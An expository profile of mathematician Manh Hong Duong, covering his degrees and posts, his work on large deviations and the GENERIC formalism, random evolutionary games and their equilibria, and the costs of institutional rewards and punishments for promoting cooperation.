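# Manh Hong Duong: career and research, from diffusion equations to models of AI regulation

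## Career and early research on diffusion equations

Manh Hong Duong, also known as Hong Duong, is Professor of Mathematics at the University of Birmingham in England. Most of his work is on partial differential equations and their links to probability. These equations describe how quantities such as heat or the density of a gas change over space and time. Since 2024 he has also co-authored papers on the regulation of artificial intelligence.

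Evolutionary game theory connects Duong's work on diffusion equations with his work on AI regulation. It studies how strategies spread in a population when individuals copy those who earn more. Its basic model is a differential equation and its harder questions are about randomness, so it suits a mathematician with Duong's training. He has worked on it for about a decade with The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and their collaboration now includes games whose players are AI users, companies and regulators. The AI papers have many authors, so their conclusions are the group's and tell us little about Duong's personal opinions on policy.

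### Degrees, posts and grants

Duong studied informatics and applied mathematics at Hanoi University of Science and Technology from 2001 to 2006, then spent two years as a junior researcher at the Hanoi Institute of Mathematics. Around the same time he helped edit the international news in the bulletin of the Vietnamese mathematical society. He took a joint master's degree at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands and the University of Kaiserslautern in Germany on a scholarship from the European Union's Erasmus Mundus scheme. He graduated cum laude in 2010 with a thesis on numerical differentiation on irregular grids.

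Duong began his doctorate at the University of Bath in October 2010 and continued it at Eindhoven from October 2012, funded by a Marie Curie fellowship. His supervisors were Johannes Zimmer at Bath and Mark Peletier at Eindhoven, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Johannes Zimmer* and Peletier's own page, *Mark Peletier*. He received the degree cum laude in September 2014 for his thesis, *Large deviation and variational approaches to generalized gradient flows*, and his department at Eindhoven chose it as the best doctoral project of that year.

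Duong was a research fellow at the University of Warwick from October 2014 to September 2017 and then a Chapman Fellow at Imperial College London. The fellowship nominally ran until September 2019, but he left in the summer of 2018 to become an assistant professor at the University of Birmingham, starting in July according to the university's profile, *Professor Hong Duong*. Birmingham made him associate professor in August 2022 and professor in August 2024. He has been an affiliate of its Institute for Data and AI since June 2025, and his inaugural lecture was scheduled for November 2026.

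Grants have funded both halves of his research. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, gave him a New Investigator Award for work on non-Markovian systems, whose next step depends on their past as well as their present state. The University of Birmingham's project page, *Variational structures, convergence to equilibrium and multiscale analysis for non-Markovian systems*, dates the award from February 2022 to June 2024. A smaller EPSRC grant supported work on defects in crystals. In game theory, a Royal Society exchange grant that began in March 2023 was for simplifying models of finite populations.

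Duong leads the EPSRC project "Evolutionary Game Theory Under Uncertainty", the grant most relevant to the later sections. It starts from the criticism, made by Teesside University in *EPSRC standard grant "Evolutionary Game Theory Under Uncertainty"*, that most work in the field treats the gains and losses in a game as known numbers, although environmental noise, missing information and estimation errors all affect them. The project aims to develop methods for games with noisy payoffs, in both infinite and finite populations, and to apply them to cooperation and bargaining. Teesside lists its end date as February 2026, whereas the University of Birmingham's record, *Evolutionary Game Theory Under Uncertainty*, lists its dates as May 2024 to June 2027.

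### Many random particles, one smooth density

A paper from his doctoral years gives a good idea of what Duong did before he came to games. It appeared in the journal *Nonlinearity*, which picked it for its highlights of 2013. Duong, Peletier and Zimmer (2013), in *GENERIC formalism of a Vlasov-Fokker-Planck equation and connection to large-deviation principles*, start with $n$ particles of mass $m$ floating in a liquid. Particle $i$ has a position $Q_i$ and a momentum $P_i$, which change according to

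$$dQ_i = \frac{P_i}{m}\,dt,$$

$$dP_i = -\nabla V(Q_i)\,dt - \frac1n\sum_{j}\nabla\psi(Q_i-Q_j)\,dt - \frac{\gamma}{m}P_i\,dt + \sqrt{2\gamma\theta}\,dW_i.$$

The first line is ordinary motion. In the second, an external potential $V$ pushes the particle, a potential $\psi$ makes the particles attract or repel one another, friction of strength $\gamma$ slows them, and the last term is a stream of random kicks from the molecules of the liquid. The kicks get stronger with the temperature $\theta$. Friction and kicks share the constant $\gamma$ because both come from the same collisions. (The paper's displayed equation omits the factor $1/n$ in front of the sum, but its energy formula and its proof both use the average.)

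Nobody can predict the path of a single particle. Suppose instead that we record only what fraction of the particles lies in each region of positions and momenta. The kicks on different particles are independent, so in a large crowd they mostly average out. And the force on each particle from all the others depends on the crowd only through those same fractions. As $n$ grows, the recorded fractions therefore settle onto a smooth density $\rho(q,p)$ that moves without any randomness, following the Vlasov-Fokker-Planck equation:

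$$\partial_t\rho = -\frac{p}{m}\cdot\nabla_q\rho \;+\; \nabla_q(V+\psi*\rho)\cdot\nabla_p\rho \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{m}\,\nabla_p\cdot(p\,\rho) \;+\; \gamma\theta\,\Delta_p\rho.$$

Each term has a counterpart in the particle equations. The kicks are represented only by the last term, a diffusion term, which spreads out the momenta as ink spreads in water. The expression $\psi*\rho$ is the interaction potential averaged over the whole cloud of particles.

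For any finite number of particles the match is imperfect, and by luck the cloud may take quite a different course. A large-deviation principle measures how unlikely that is. Roughly, for a possible history $\rho$ of the cloud over a time $T$,

$$\text{Prob}(\rho_n\approx\rho)\;\approx\; e^{-nI(\rho)},$$

where $\rho_n$ is the actual record of the $n$ particles and $I$, the rate function, is a cost that is zero for the predicted history and positive for every other. The three authors give $I$ explicitly. Take the history in question and find the additional force $h$ that would have to act on the particles to produce it. Then

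$$I(\rho)=\frac{1}{4\gamma\theta}\int_0^T\!\!\int |h_t|^2\,d\rho_t\,dt.$$

For example, suppose $\gamma=\theta=1$ and the cloud moves as if a constant extra force of 0.2 had acted on every particle for one unit of time. The rate functional for this history is $0.2^2/4=0.01$. With 1,000 particles, the history has a probability of around $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000. With 10,000 particles, the probability is around $e^{-100}$, so the history would practically never occur. Because the rate functional has $\gamma\theta$ in its denominator, stronger noise makes departures from the expected behavior more likely. The rate functional is infinite for some histories, such as one in which particles change place without the momentum to carry them there, because the random kicks act only on momentum.

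The proof uses an existing large-deviation theorem by Budhiraja, Dupuis and Fischer for weakly interacting particles; the new part is showing that the cost is given by the formula above. The proof also assumes that $V$ and $\psi$ are smooth, with bounded second derivatives. This excludes gravitational and electrostatic forces, which grow without bound at short distances. The authors acknowledge these limits and call the theorem secondary to the general structure it suggests.

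### Splitting the motion with GENERIC

That structure is GENERIC, the "General Equation for Non-Equilibrium Reversible-Irreversible Coupling", a framework that physicists first developed in the 1990s for complex fluids. If $z$ is the state of a system, $E$ its energy and $S$ its entropy, then a GENERIC equation has the form

$$\partial_t z = L\,dE + M\,dS.$$

Here $dE$ and $dS$ are derivatives with respect to the state. The operator $L$ is antisymmetric (and satisfies a further condition, the Jacobi identity, familiar from classical mechanics), and it generates the reversible part of the motion, the part that would look equally lawful if time ran backwards. The operator $M$ is symmetric and never negative, and it generates the irreversible part. Two degeneracy conditions keep the parts out of each other's way:

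$$L\,dS=0,\qquad M\,dE=0.$$

The first and second laws of thermodynamics follow directly from these conditions. Energy changes at the rate $dE\cdot L\,dE+dE\cdot M\,dS$. The first term is zero because $L$ is antisymmetric, and the second is zero because $M$ is symmetric and $M\,dE=0$, so energy stays constant. Entropy changes at the rate $dS\cdot L\,dE+dS\cdot M\,dS$, where the first term is also zero and the second cannot be negative, so entropy never decreases.

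The Vlasov-Fokker-Planck equation does not fit this form on its own, because the particles exchange energy with the liquid and so their own energy changes. The paper adds a single number $e$, the energy of the liquid, which changes by exactly the opposite amount. Friction heats the liquid, and the kicks take heat out of it. The paper calls this mathematically "no more than a trick", though one with a physical meaning. With $e$ included, $L\,dE$ reproduces the terms for motion and forces, and $M\,dS$ reproduces friction and diffusion.

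The large deviations explain the conditions $L\,dS=0$ and $M\,dE=0$, which can otherwise seem arbitrary. The entropy arises because a density carries less information than a full list of particles. A great many lists give the same density, and the entropy counts them. It therefore depends on the density point by point, which is why $L\,dS=0$. The condition $M\,dE=0$ comes from the conservation of total energy. The cost $I$ can also be written using only $L$, $M$, $E$ and $S$, as the accumulated squared mismatch between the two sides of the GENERIC equation, with $M$ setting the scale. A history solves the equation exactly when the mismatch is zero, so solving the equation becomes a matter of minimising a quantity. This formulation makes sense for any GENERIC system, including those with no underlying particles. The paper makes it exact for the Vlasov-Fokker-Planck equation, but for other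 systems it remains a formal proposal, without the functional analysis that a proof would need.

Much of Duong's later work in analysis concerns coarse-graining, the replacement of a detailed model by one with fewer variables. *Variational approach to coarse-graining of generalized gradient flows* (Duong, Lamacz and colleagues, 2017) develops a technique for coarse-graining limits that draws on the same large-deviation structure. Duong also helped Peletier supervise Upanshu Sharma's Eindhoven thesis on the subject. He and G. A. Pavliotis extended the GENERIC description to interacting particles with memory. *Non-reversible processes* (Duong and Ottobre, 2021) gives formulas for translating between GENERIC and hypocoercivity, an alternative way of splitting a random process into reversible and non-reversible parts. *A hybrid approach to model reduction of Generalized Langevin Dynamics* (Colangeli,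 Duong and Muntean, 2025) proves that certain simplifications of a particle model give the same result in any order. A January 2026 preprint with H. D. Nguyen and W. Tao returns to interacting particles and allows the singular forces that the 2013 paper did not cover.

### The game theory that the later work uses

Evolutionary game theory also begins with many individuals who behave partly at random and uses a smooth equation to describe very large populations. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the theory in 1973 to explain animal behaviour. Each individual is a player with a strategy, and a payoff is what a player gains or loses in one encounter, given everyone's strategies.

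Take two drivers whose road a snowdrift has blocked. Each can cooperate (get out and shovel) or defect (stay in the car). Getting home is worth 4 and clearing the road costs 2, which the two share if both shovel. The payoffs to the player in the left-hand column are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| Defect | 4 | 0 |

Now imagine a very large population in which a share $x$ cooperates and people meet at random. A cooperator earns $f_C=3x+2(1-x)=2+x$ on average, and a defector earns $f_D=4x$. Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. With two strategies this comes to

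$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(f_C-f_D)=x(1-x)(2-3x).$$

An equilibrium is a mix that no longer changes, so the right-hand side must be zero. This happens at $x=0$, $x=1$ and $x=2/3$. Only $x=2/3$ is stable, meaning that the population returns to it after any small disturbance. If cooperators fall to half the population, they earn 2.5 while defectors earn 2, so the cooperators' share rises. If they climb to 80 per cent, they earn 2.8 while defectors earn 3.2, so the cooperators' share falls. A population of pure defectors, at $x=0$, is unstable because a few cooperators among them would do well and multiply. At $x=2/3$ everyone earns about 2.67 on average, less than the 3 they would all earn if everybody shovelled.

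If shovelling alone brings $-1$ instead of 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each does better by defecting. Then $f_C-f_D=-1$ whatever the mix of strategies, and cooperation dies out from any starting point below $x=1$.

Real populations are finite, and in them chance matters. In the copying rule that much of this literature uses, a randomly chosen player A compares payoffs with another, B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

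$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}.$$

The selection strength $\beta$ sets how strongly payoff differences affect who is copied. At $\beta=0$, a player copies another with probability 1/2, whatever their payoffs. In the snowdrift game at half cooperation, the payoff gap is 0.5 (ignoring the small correction for players not meeting themselves), and a defector who compares payoffs with a cooperator switches with probability 0.51 when $\beta=0.1$, 0.62 when $\beta=1$ and 0.99 when $\beta=10$. In a very large population the random comparisons average out, much as the kicks on the particles did, and for small $\beta$ the population follows the replicator equation at a slower speed.

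In a finite population without mutation, though, the process halts only when everyone has the same strategy. One therefore asks for the fixation probability, the chance that a single newcomer's strategy eventually takes over. For one cooperator among $N-1$ defectors it is

$$\left[1+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\prod_{j=1}^{k}e^{-\beta\,(f_C(j)-f_D(j))}\right]^{-1},$$

where $f_C(j)$ and $f_D(j)$ are the average payoffs when there are $j$ cooperators. At $\beta=0$ this is simply $1/N$, or one in a hundred for a population of 100. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a selection strength of only 0.1 cuts it to about one in 300,000.

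## Counting the equilibria of games with random payoffs

In the snowdrift game, four known payoffs determine the stable mix, in which two thirds of the drivers shovel. Duong argues in the University of Birmingham's *Mathematician pairs two seemingly unrelated theories to boost understanding* that the model needs randomness when nobody knows the payoffs that well. He and Han therefore study random games, in which each payoff is drawn from a probability distribution and then stays fixed. Their collaboration began with the question of how many equilibria such a game has on average, and how many of them are stable.

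They count only mixed equilibria, in which every strategy is in use. A state in which everyone plays the same strategy is always an equilibrium of the replicator equation, because nobody has a different strategy to copy.

In 2012, before Duong worked on the problem, Han, Arne Traulsen and Chaitanya Gokhale calculated the probability of each possible number of equilibria by solving the equations directly, which restricted them to small groups. Han was a postdoctoral fellow at the Free University of Brussels before he moved to Teesside in 2014, according to Teesside University. The acknowledgements in Duong and Han's first joint paper, *On the expected number of equilibria in a multi-player multi-strategy evolutionary game* (2014), include both Han's Belgian funder and a seminar at Eindhoven, so the two apparently started working together while Duong was finishing his doctorate there.

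### From payoffs to polynomials

Suppose people meet in groups of $d$ players and choose between strategies A and B. A share $x$ of the population plays A. Write $\beta_k$ for what A earns minus what B earns when $k$ of the other $d-1$ players choose A. In a mixed equilibrium both strategies earn the same on average:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\beta_k\binom{d-1}{k}x^k(1-x)^{d-1-k}=0.$$

The factors after $\beta_k$ are the probability of meeting exactly $k$ A-players. Now divide by $(1-x)^{d-1}$ and set $y=x/(1-x)$, the ratio of A-players to B-players:

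$$\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\beta_k\binom{d-1}{k}y^k=0.$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $y$ goes from 0 to infinity, so each mixed equilibrium corresponds to one positive root of this polynomial. There are at most $d-1$ of them.

For two players the equation is $\beta_0+\beta_1y=0$, whose only root, $y=-\beta_0/\beta_1$, is positive when $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ have opposite signs. If all four payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each $\beta$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a mixed equilibrium exists with probability 1/2. The equilibrium is stable if each strategy does better than the other when it is rare. This requires $\beta_0>0>\beta_1$, which has probability 1/4. In the snowdrift game, for example, $\beta_0=2$ and $\beta_1=-1$ give a stable equilibrium at $y=2$, or $x=2/3$. If the signs are reversed, the equilibrium is unstable, and a small change in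 the mix of strategies moves the population to all A or all B.

Larger groups need another method, because no general formula exists for the roots of polynomials of degree five or more. Duong and Han used a 1995 theorem by Alan Edelman and Eric Kostlan that gives the average number of roots without solving for them. It requires the $\beta_k$ to have a joint Gaussian distribution (the bell-shaped normal distribution, extended to several numbers at once) with mean zero. Duong and Han also assumed that the $\beta_k$ are independent and have equal variance.

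In geometric terms, the numbers $\binom{d-1}{k}y^k$ are the coordinates of a point in $d$-dimensional space. As $y$ grows from zero to infinity, the direction of that point from the origin traces a curve on a sphere of radius 1. The random payoffs define a random direction, and $y$ is a root whenever the two directions are at right angles. The average number of roots is the length of the curve divided by $\pi$. For two players the curve is a quarter circle of length $\pi/2$, so the average is again 1/2.

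With three players, a game has 0.77 mixed equilibria on average. These correspond to the positive roots of $\beta_0+2\beta_1y+\beta_2y^2=0$. In half of all games $\beta_0$ and $\beta_2$ have opposite signs, so there is exactly one such root. An average of 0.77 then implies that about 13 per cent of games have two mixed equilibria and 37 per cent have none.

### How the number grows

The 2014 paper showed that the average grows at least as fast as $\sqrt d$ and at most as fast as $d^{3/4}$. *Analysis of the expected density of internal equilibria* (Duong and Han, 2015) lowered the upper bound to a multiple of $\sqrt{d-1}\,\ln(d-1)$, which fixed the growth exponent at 1/2. Both papers were published in journals in 2016. In 2022 Van Hao Can, Duong and Viet Hung Pham also found the constant, showing that the average is close to $\sqrt{(d-1)/2}$ for large groups. A game with 101 players thus has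 about seven mixed equilibria on average, although it could have as many as 100.

On average, half of the equilibria are stable, whatever the size of the group. This is because reversing the sign of every $\beta_k$ keeps the roots the same but swaps the stable and unstable equilibria, and the reversed game is as likely as the original.

These results are for symmetric games, in which a player's payoff depends only on how many others choose each strategy. *Random evolutionary games and random polynomials* (Duong and Han 2023, published in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* in 2025) studies asymmetric games, in which the payoff also depends on which of the others choose each strategy, as when the members of a group differ in size or role. In the three-player example, the middle coefficient of the symmetric game is $2\beta_1$, one random number doubled. In the asymmetric game it is the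 sum of two independent random numbers, which partly cancel, so its typical size is $\sqrt2$ instead of 2. In general, the square root of the binomial coefficient replaces the binomial coefficient. This turns the equation into a Kostlan-Shub-Smale polynomial, a type that mathematicians already understood well, and the average number of equilibria is exactly $\sqrt{d-1}/2$.

| Players | Most possible | Average, symmetric | Average, asymmetric |
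|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

The symmetric average is never smaller, and Duong and Han conclude that symmetry increases biological diversity. I take "diversity" here to mean the number of possible outcomes rather than the number of types that coexist. A population rests at one equilibrium at a time, and with two strategies every mixed equilibrium contains the same two types.

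The preprint also has a gap. For games with two strategies, it equates the number of positive roots with half the number of real roots. This is true on average but not in every game. A two-player game, for example, always has one real root, which is positive only half the time. The formula for the average still holds, but the formula for the variance does not follow from this step.

### Correlated payoffs and mutation

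Payoffs in the same environment often rise and fall together. Duong, Tran and Han allowed for this in *On the expected number of internal equilibria in random evolutionary games* (2017) and found that the average numbers of equilibria and of stable equilibria both fall as a strategy's payoffs in different groups become more strongly correlated. In the extreme case, each strategy earns the same in every group, so all the $\beta_k$ are equal, one strategy always does better and no mixed equilibrium exists.

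Mutation generally has the opposite effect. In the replicator-mutator equation, some individuals switch strategy at random, and Duong and Han (2019) generally observed more mixed equilibria with mutation than without it in *On equilibrium properties of the replicator-mutator equation in deterministic and random games*. Some of these are probably pure states shifted slightly by mutation. For example, where everyone would otherwise cooperate, mutation keeps producing a few defectors, so the population settles at a mix close to full cooperation. Each type of two-player social dilemma has a fixed number of equilibria without mutation, but Duong and Han (2021) showed in *Statistics of the number of equilibria in random social dilemma evolutionary games* that mutation makes the number depend on the exact payoffs.

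### Two and three populations

The games so far have involved a single population. Many conflicts involve groups with different choices, such as governments, firms and communities, or the developers, users and regulators of AI. In *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, Song, Duong and Han (2026) study games with two and three such populations. Each population has two strategies, and its members interact in pairs, both with each other and with members of the other populations. They derive most of the probabilities exactly and check them against a million simulated games per setting.

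With two populations, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the shares that play the first strategy in each. The first strategy's payoff advantage in population 1 is

$$f_1=a_1x_1+a_2x_2+a_3,$$

and in population 2 it is $f_2=b_1x_1+b_2x_2+b_3$. In a fully mixed equilibrium both are zero and both populations keep both strategies. How often one exists depends on what the modeller treats as random. If the payoffs are independent Gaussian draws, the probability is 0.216. If the six coefficients are, it is only 1/12, or 0.083.

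The reason is that each coefficient is a sum of payoffs, and some payoffs enter two coefficients with opposite signs. When $x_2=0$, for example, $f_1$ equals $a_3$ at $x_1=0$ and $a_1+a_3$ at $x_1=1$. If one draws the coefficients, both values contain all of $a_3$, so their correlation is 0.71 and they have opposite signs with probability 1/4. If one draws the payoffs instead, part of $a_3$ cancels against part of $a_1$, which lowers the correlation to 0.5 and raises the probability of opposite signs to 1/3. A fully mixed equilibrium requires both advantages to be zero at the same point, so more frequent changes of sign make it more likely.

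Drawing the payoffs at random, rather than the coefficients, also seems better for a reason the paper does not discuss. Which strategy a modeller calls "first" is arbitrary, so it should not affect the result. But with random coefficients, the probability of a sign change is 1/4 when $x_2=0$ and 0.196 when $x_2=1$, so renaming the strategies of population 2 would change the result. With random payoffs, the probability is 1/3 in both cases.

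Under either method, a fully mixed equilibrium that exists is stable with probability 1/4. Reversing the sign of $f_1$, of $f_2$, of both or of neither gives four equally likely games with the same equilibrium, which is stable in exactly one of them.

That argument fails if payoffs come only from encounters between the populations, as between buyers and sellers. Song and colleagues call these diversity games and prove in a lemma that they never have a stable fully mixed equilibrium. Since a population's own mix then has no effect on its own payoff advantage, $a_1=b_2=0$. Small deviations $e_1$ and $e_2$ from the equilibrium change according to

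$$\frac{de_1}{dt}=x_1(1-x_1)\,a_2\,e_2,\qquad \frac{de_2}{dt}=x_2(1-x_2)\,b_1\,e_1.$$

Neither equation has a term that shrinks a population's own deviation. If $a_2$ and $b_1$ have the same sign, deviations can reinforce each other and the equilibrium is a saddle. The populations approach it from some directions but move away from it in almost all cases. If the signs differ, the equilibrium is a centre, and the populations circle around it without getting closer. Tax inspection is an example. Widespread cheating makes inspections worthwhile, and frequent inspections make cheating unprofitable. Once taxpayers are honest, inspections are no longer worthwhile, and cheating returns. The same reasoning applies to three populations, because the growth rates of small deviations add up to zero and so cannot all be negative.

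A fully mixed equilibrium, in which all strategies coexist, exists in a quarter of diversity games and in a quarter of games with payoffs only *within* each population. The two models differ in how often that coexistence is stable, and in the second it is stable in a quarter of the cases.

With three populations and drawn payoffs, full mixing becomes rarer, but games with several stable equilibria become more common:

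| | Two populations | Three populations |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mixed equilibrium exists | 21.6% | 9.2% |
| Fully mixed equilibrium exists and is stable | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| No stable equilibrium | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Exactly one stable equilibrium | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| Two or more stable equilibria | 34.6% | 41.4% |
| Average number of stable equilibria | 1.39 | 1.51 |

With a million games per setting, the rise from 34.6 to 41.4 per cent is far too large to be sampling error. The higher average comes from equilibria in which some populations are mixed and others are not, whose contribution rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Pure states contribute an average of exactly one stable equilibrium per game in both settings (four states with probability 1/4 each, or eight with probability 1/8 each).

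### Applying the probabilities to a real conflict

Several of these results do not depend on the Gaussian assumption. The two-player results hold without it, as does the probability of 1/3 for a sign change, which is the chance that a given one of three independent draws from the same distribution lies between the other two. For large asymmetric games with two strategies, Duong and Han prove that a wide class of distributions gives the same leading term, $\sqrt{d-1}/2$. For symmetric games, they have simulations with three distributions and a conjecture. The value 0.216, however, is a result for Gaussian payoffs.

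Independence is a stronger assumption, as the results on correlation show. It is also a problem in the early papers when there are more than two strategies. Each equation then compares a different strategy with the last one, so the last strategy's payoffs appear in every equation. The equations are therefore not independent, although the 1995 theorem requires them to be. Duong and Han acknowledged this in 2014 but kept the assumption for their calculations with three and four strategies.

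The assumption that neither strategy has an advantage on average seems to me the least realistic. People who model a conflict usually know something about who gains from what. Suppose that in a two-player game cooperation earns less than defection by one standard deviation on average, whatever the other player does. The chance of a mixed equilibrium then falls from 50 to 27 per cent. If defection always earns more, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the chance is zero. Song and colleagues call their numbers benchmarks for the specified models and propose correlated or empirically calibrated payoffs as a next step. Their payoffs also stay fixed while the populations adapt, so the probabilities do not apply to conflicts whose stakes change along the way.

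Random games can still be useful as benchmarks. A model of two fishing villages might predict a lasting mix of quota-keepers and poachers in both. Only about one random game in twenty has such a stable state, so the prediction probably depends on particular payoffs, and the modeller should find out which ones and how well anyone knows them. In about a third of random games, the outcome also depends on how many people poach today, so even perfect knowledge of the payoffs would not be enough to predict it. A modeller with rough estimates could repeatedly draw payoffs from the plausible range for these two villages and count how often the predicted mix remains stable.

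## What it costs an institution to promote cooperation

If poachers do better than quota-keepers in the two fishing villages, an outside body can change the payoffs by paying the quota-keepers or fining the poachers, but either policy costs money. In *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, Duong and Han (2021) ask how an institution can secure a given level of cooperation at the lowest expected cost. The same question comes up in the AI models, where regulators receive the rewards.

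Their main example is the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give the other player a larger benefit $b$, and a defector gives nothing. Two cooperators earn $b-c$ each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns $b$ and the cooperator loses $c$.

In a population of $N$ people with $i$ cooperators, a cooperator can meet $i-1$ other cooperators, while a defector can meet all $i$. Their average payoffs are

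$$f_C=\frac{(i-1)b}{N-1}-c,\qquad f_D=\frac{ib}{N-1},$$

so a cooperator always earns $c+b/(N-1)$ less than a defector, however many cooperators there are. Most of the exact results below depend on this constant gap.

### The smallest incentive that works

If the institution either adds $\theta$ to every cooperator's payoff or fines every defector $\theta$, a cooperator's advantage over a defector becomes $\theta-c-b/(N-1)$. Under the copying rule for finite populations, the number of cooperators is then $e^{\beta(\theta-c-b/(N-1))}$ times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one.

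When mutation is rare, nearly everyone follows the same strategy nearly all the time. Now and then a mutant appears, and its strategy either dies out or takes over. Cooperators who take over must pass through $N-1$ mixed states, and defectors who take over pass through the same states in reverse. The odds of one takeover against the other are therefore the product of $N-1$ equal factors. They are also the odds of finding the population in full cooperation rather than full defection. If $\omega$ is the share of time spent in full cooperation, then

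$$\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}=e^{\beta(N-1)\left(\theta-c-\frac{b}{N-1}\right)},$$

and the smallest incentive that achieves $\omega$ is

$$\theta_{\min}=c+\frac{b}{N-1}+\frac{1}{\beta(N-1)}\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}.$$

Take $N=101$, $b=2$, $c=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. Without an incentive, this population cooperates for about one part in 27,000 of the time. For 90 per cent cooperation the formula gives $1+0.02+0.22=1.24$. The first two terms cancel the disadvantage of cooperating, which on its own would bring cooperation to 50 per cent. The last term is a margin against luck, and a target of 99 per cent would raise it from 0.22 to 0.46. The margin shrinks as selection gets stronger, because players then seldom copy somebody who earns less. (The paper's comment on its formula has this the wrong way round for targets above one half.)

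### Reward or punishment

The total bill also depends on how many people the institution pays or fines, and for how long. Let $n_{k,i}$ be the expected number of rounds with $i$ cooperators after a start with $k$, where a round gives one player the chance to copy another. The expected cost of rewards is

$$E_r(\theta)=\frac{\theta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(n_{1,i}+n_{N-1,i})\,i.$$

For punishment, $N-i$ replaces the final $i$, because the institution pays to fine the defectors. The factor of one half comes from assuming that the contest is equally likely to start with a lone cooperator or a lone defector.

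Duong and Han prove that reward is cheaper for the institution when the incentive $\theta$ is below $c+b/(N-1)$, and punishment is cheaper when it is above. At that value neither cooperation nor defection has an advantage, so on average the institution meets as many cooperators as defectors. With a larger incentive, cooperators tend to spread, leaving more people to reward and fewer to fine. Any target above 50 per cent cooperation needs an incentive above that value, so punishment is the cheaper way to reach it, provided that money spent on fines and on rewards is equally effective.

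In the example, though, the difference is tiny. Over the contest's average length of about 1,050 rounds, rewards cost about 65,900 and punishments about 65,000. If punishments were even 2 per cent less efficient than rewards, rewards would cost less.

The near-tie comes from assuming that contests are equally likely to start with a lone defector or a lone cooperator. In a population that cooperates 90 per cent of the time, nine contests in ten begin with a lone defector. With that weighting, rewards in the example cost about 87,300 and punishments only 24,000. Duong and Han discuss the assumption in later papers on incentives, written with C. M. Durbac of Birmingham. In *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (2022), the three acknowledge that equal starts may be wrong in the long run and say that their results suit an intermediate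 timescale.

Both totals leave out the periods when everyone follows the same strategy. An institution that keeps rewarding all 101 members of a fully cooperative population pays 125 every round, while one that relies on fines pays nothing. Punishment therefore looks better on cost than the original comparison suggests.

### When a larger incentive costs less

Duong and Han show that the cheapest policy is the smallest incentive that meets the target, provided the selection strength is below a critical value. Above that value, the cost rises, falls and then rises again as the incentive $\theta$ grows, so a larger incentive can cost less. They prove that the cost falls only once for populations of up to 100 and conjecture the same for larger ones.

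The dip occurs because a larger incentive can shorten the competition between the two strategies. If neither has much of an advantage, the number of cooperators fluctuates for a long time, and the institution pays throughout. Under strong selection, a small increase in $\theta$ is enough to give cooperators a clear advantage, which ends the fluctuations sooner.

Their smallest example has three players, with $b=1.8$ and $c=1$, and a critical strength of 5.75. At $\beta=10$, the minimum incentive for 70 per cent cooperation is 1.94, at a total cost of 26.45. Raising the incentive to 2.16 lowers the cost by 3 per cent, to 25.61, and lifts cooperation above 99 per cent. The saving is larger with 101 players and extremely strong selection, where the cost drops by about 40 per cent as soon as $\theta$ passes the point at which the strategies have equal payoffs.

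With 50 players the critical strength is 3.04. The earlier example, at $\beta=0.1$, is far below the threshold for its size, so 1.24 is the cheapest choice there. The thresholds depend on the scale of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. An institution would have to estimate from people's behaviour how strongly they respond to the stakes in question, and Duong and Han cite experiments that have done so.

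### Paying according to the number of cooperators

An institution that can count the cooperators can choose between rewards and fines in each round. In the mixed scheme that Duong and colleagues study, it rewards all cooperators or fines all defectors, whichever is cheaper, so the scheme never costs more than reward or punishment alone. When rewards and fines are equally efficient, the institution pays rewards while cooperators are the minority and switches to fines once they are the majority.

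The saving can be large. These are the approximate costs in the example with 101 players and a 90 per cent target:

| | Equal starts | Starts weighted nine to one |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 65,900 | 87,300 |
| Punishment only | 65,000 | 24,000 |
| Mixed | 17,300 | 12,300 |

The scheme does require an institution that always knows how many people cooperate, which is hard when defectors have reason to hide.

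An institution can also reward cooperators only while there are at most $t$ of them. In *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*, Duong, Durbac and Han (2024) find that this makes the minimum incentive $(N-1)/t$ times as large. For $t=1$, they prove that the total cost never falls as the incentive rises, so the dip in cost disappears.

Their argument for such a scheme is that cooperators may survive without help once they are common. In the donation game they don't, because defectors earn more however many cooperators there are. With $t=1$, the institution in the example would have to pay a lone cooperator 124 per round. As soon as a second person cooperates, the payments stop and defectors earn more again, so the population usually falls back to one cooperator. It can stay near that point for millions of rounds, at an expected cost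 of roughly 800 million. The case $t=1$ is useful mainly because it allows a proof. Larger values of $t$ may do better, and the 2022 paper cites earlier work in which many thresholds beat paying everyone.

### Games in which the gap varies

The snowdrift game has no constant gap, since shovelling gives the higher payoff when few others do it. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, extend the analysis to such games and replace the constant gap in the formula for $\theta_{\min}$ with the gap's average over all mixed states. They derive exact cost results only for very weak selection and, in some games, very strong selection. They rely on numerical calculations for intermediate selection strengths, and these again show a change in the shape of the cost curve.

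With 101 drivers and the payoffs used earlier, cooperators earn 0.475 more than defectors on average. At $\beta=0.1$, the formula predicts that the population is fully cooperative 99 per cent of the time without any incentive, whereas the replicator equation predicts a stable mix in which two thirds cooperate. The formula assumes that everyone adopts the same strategy before the next mutant appears. A stable mix delays this, and under strong selection the delay becomes so long that the assumption is hard to defend.

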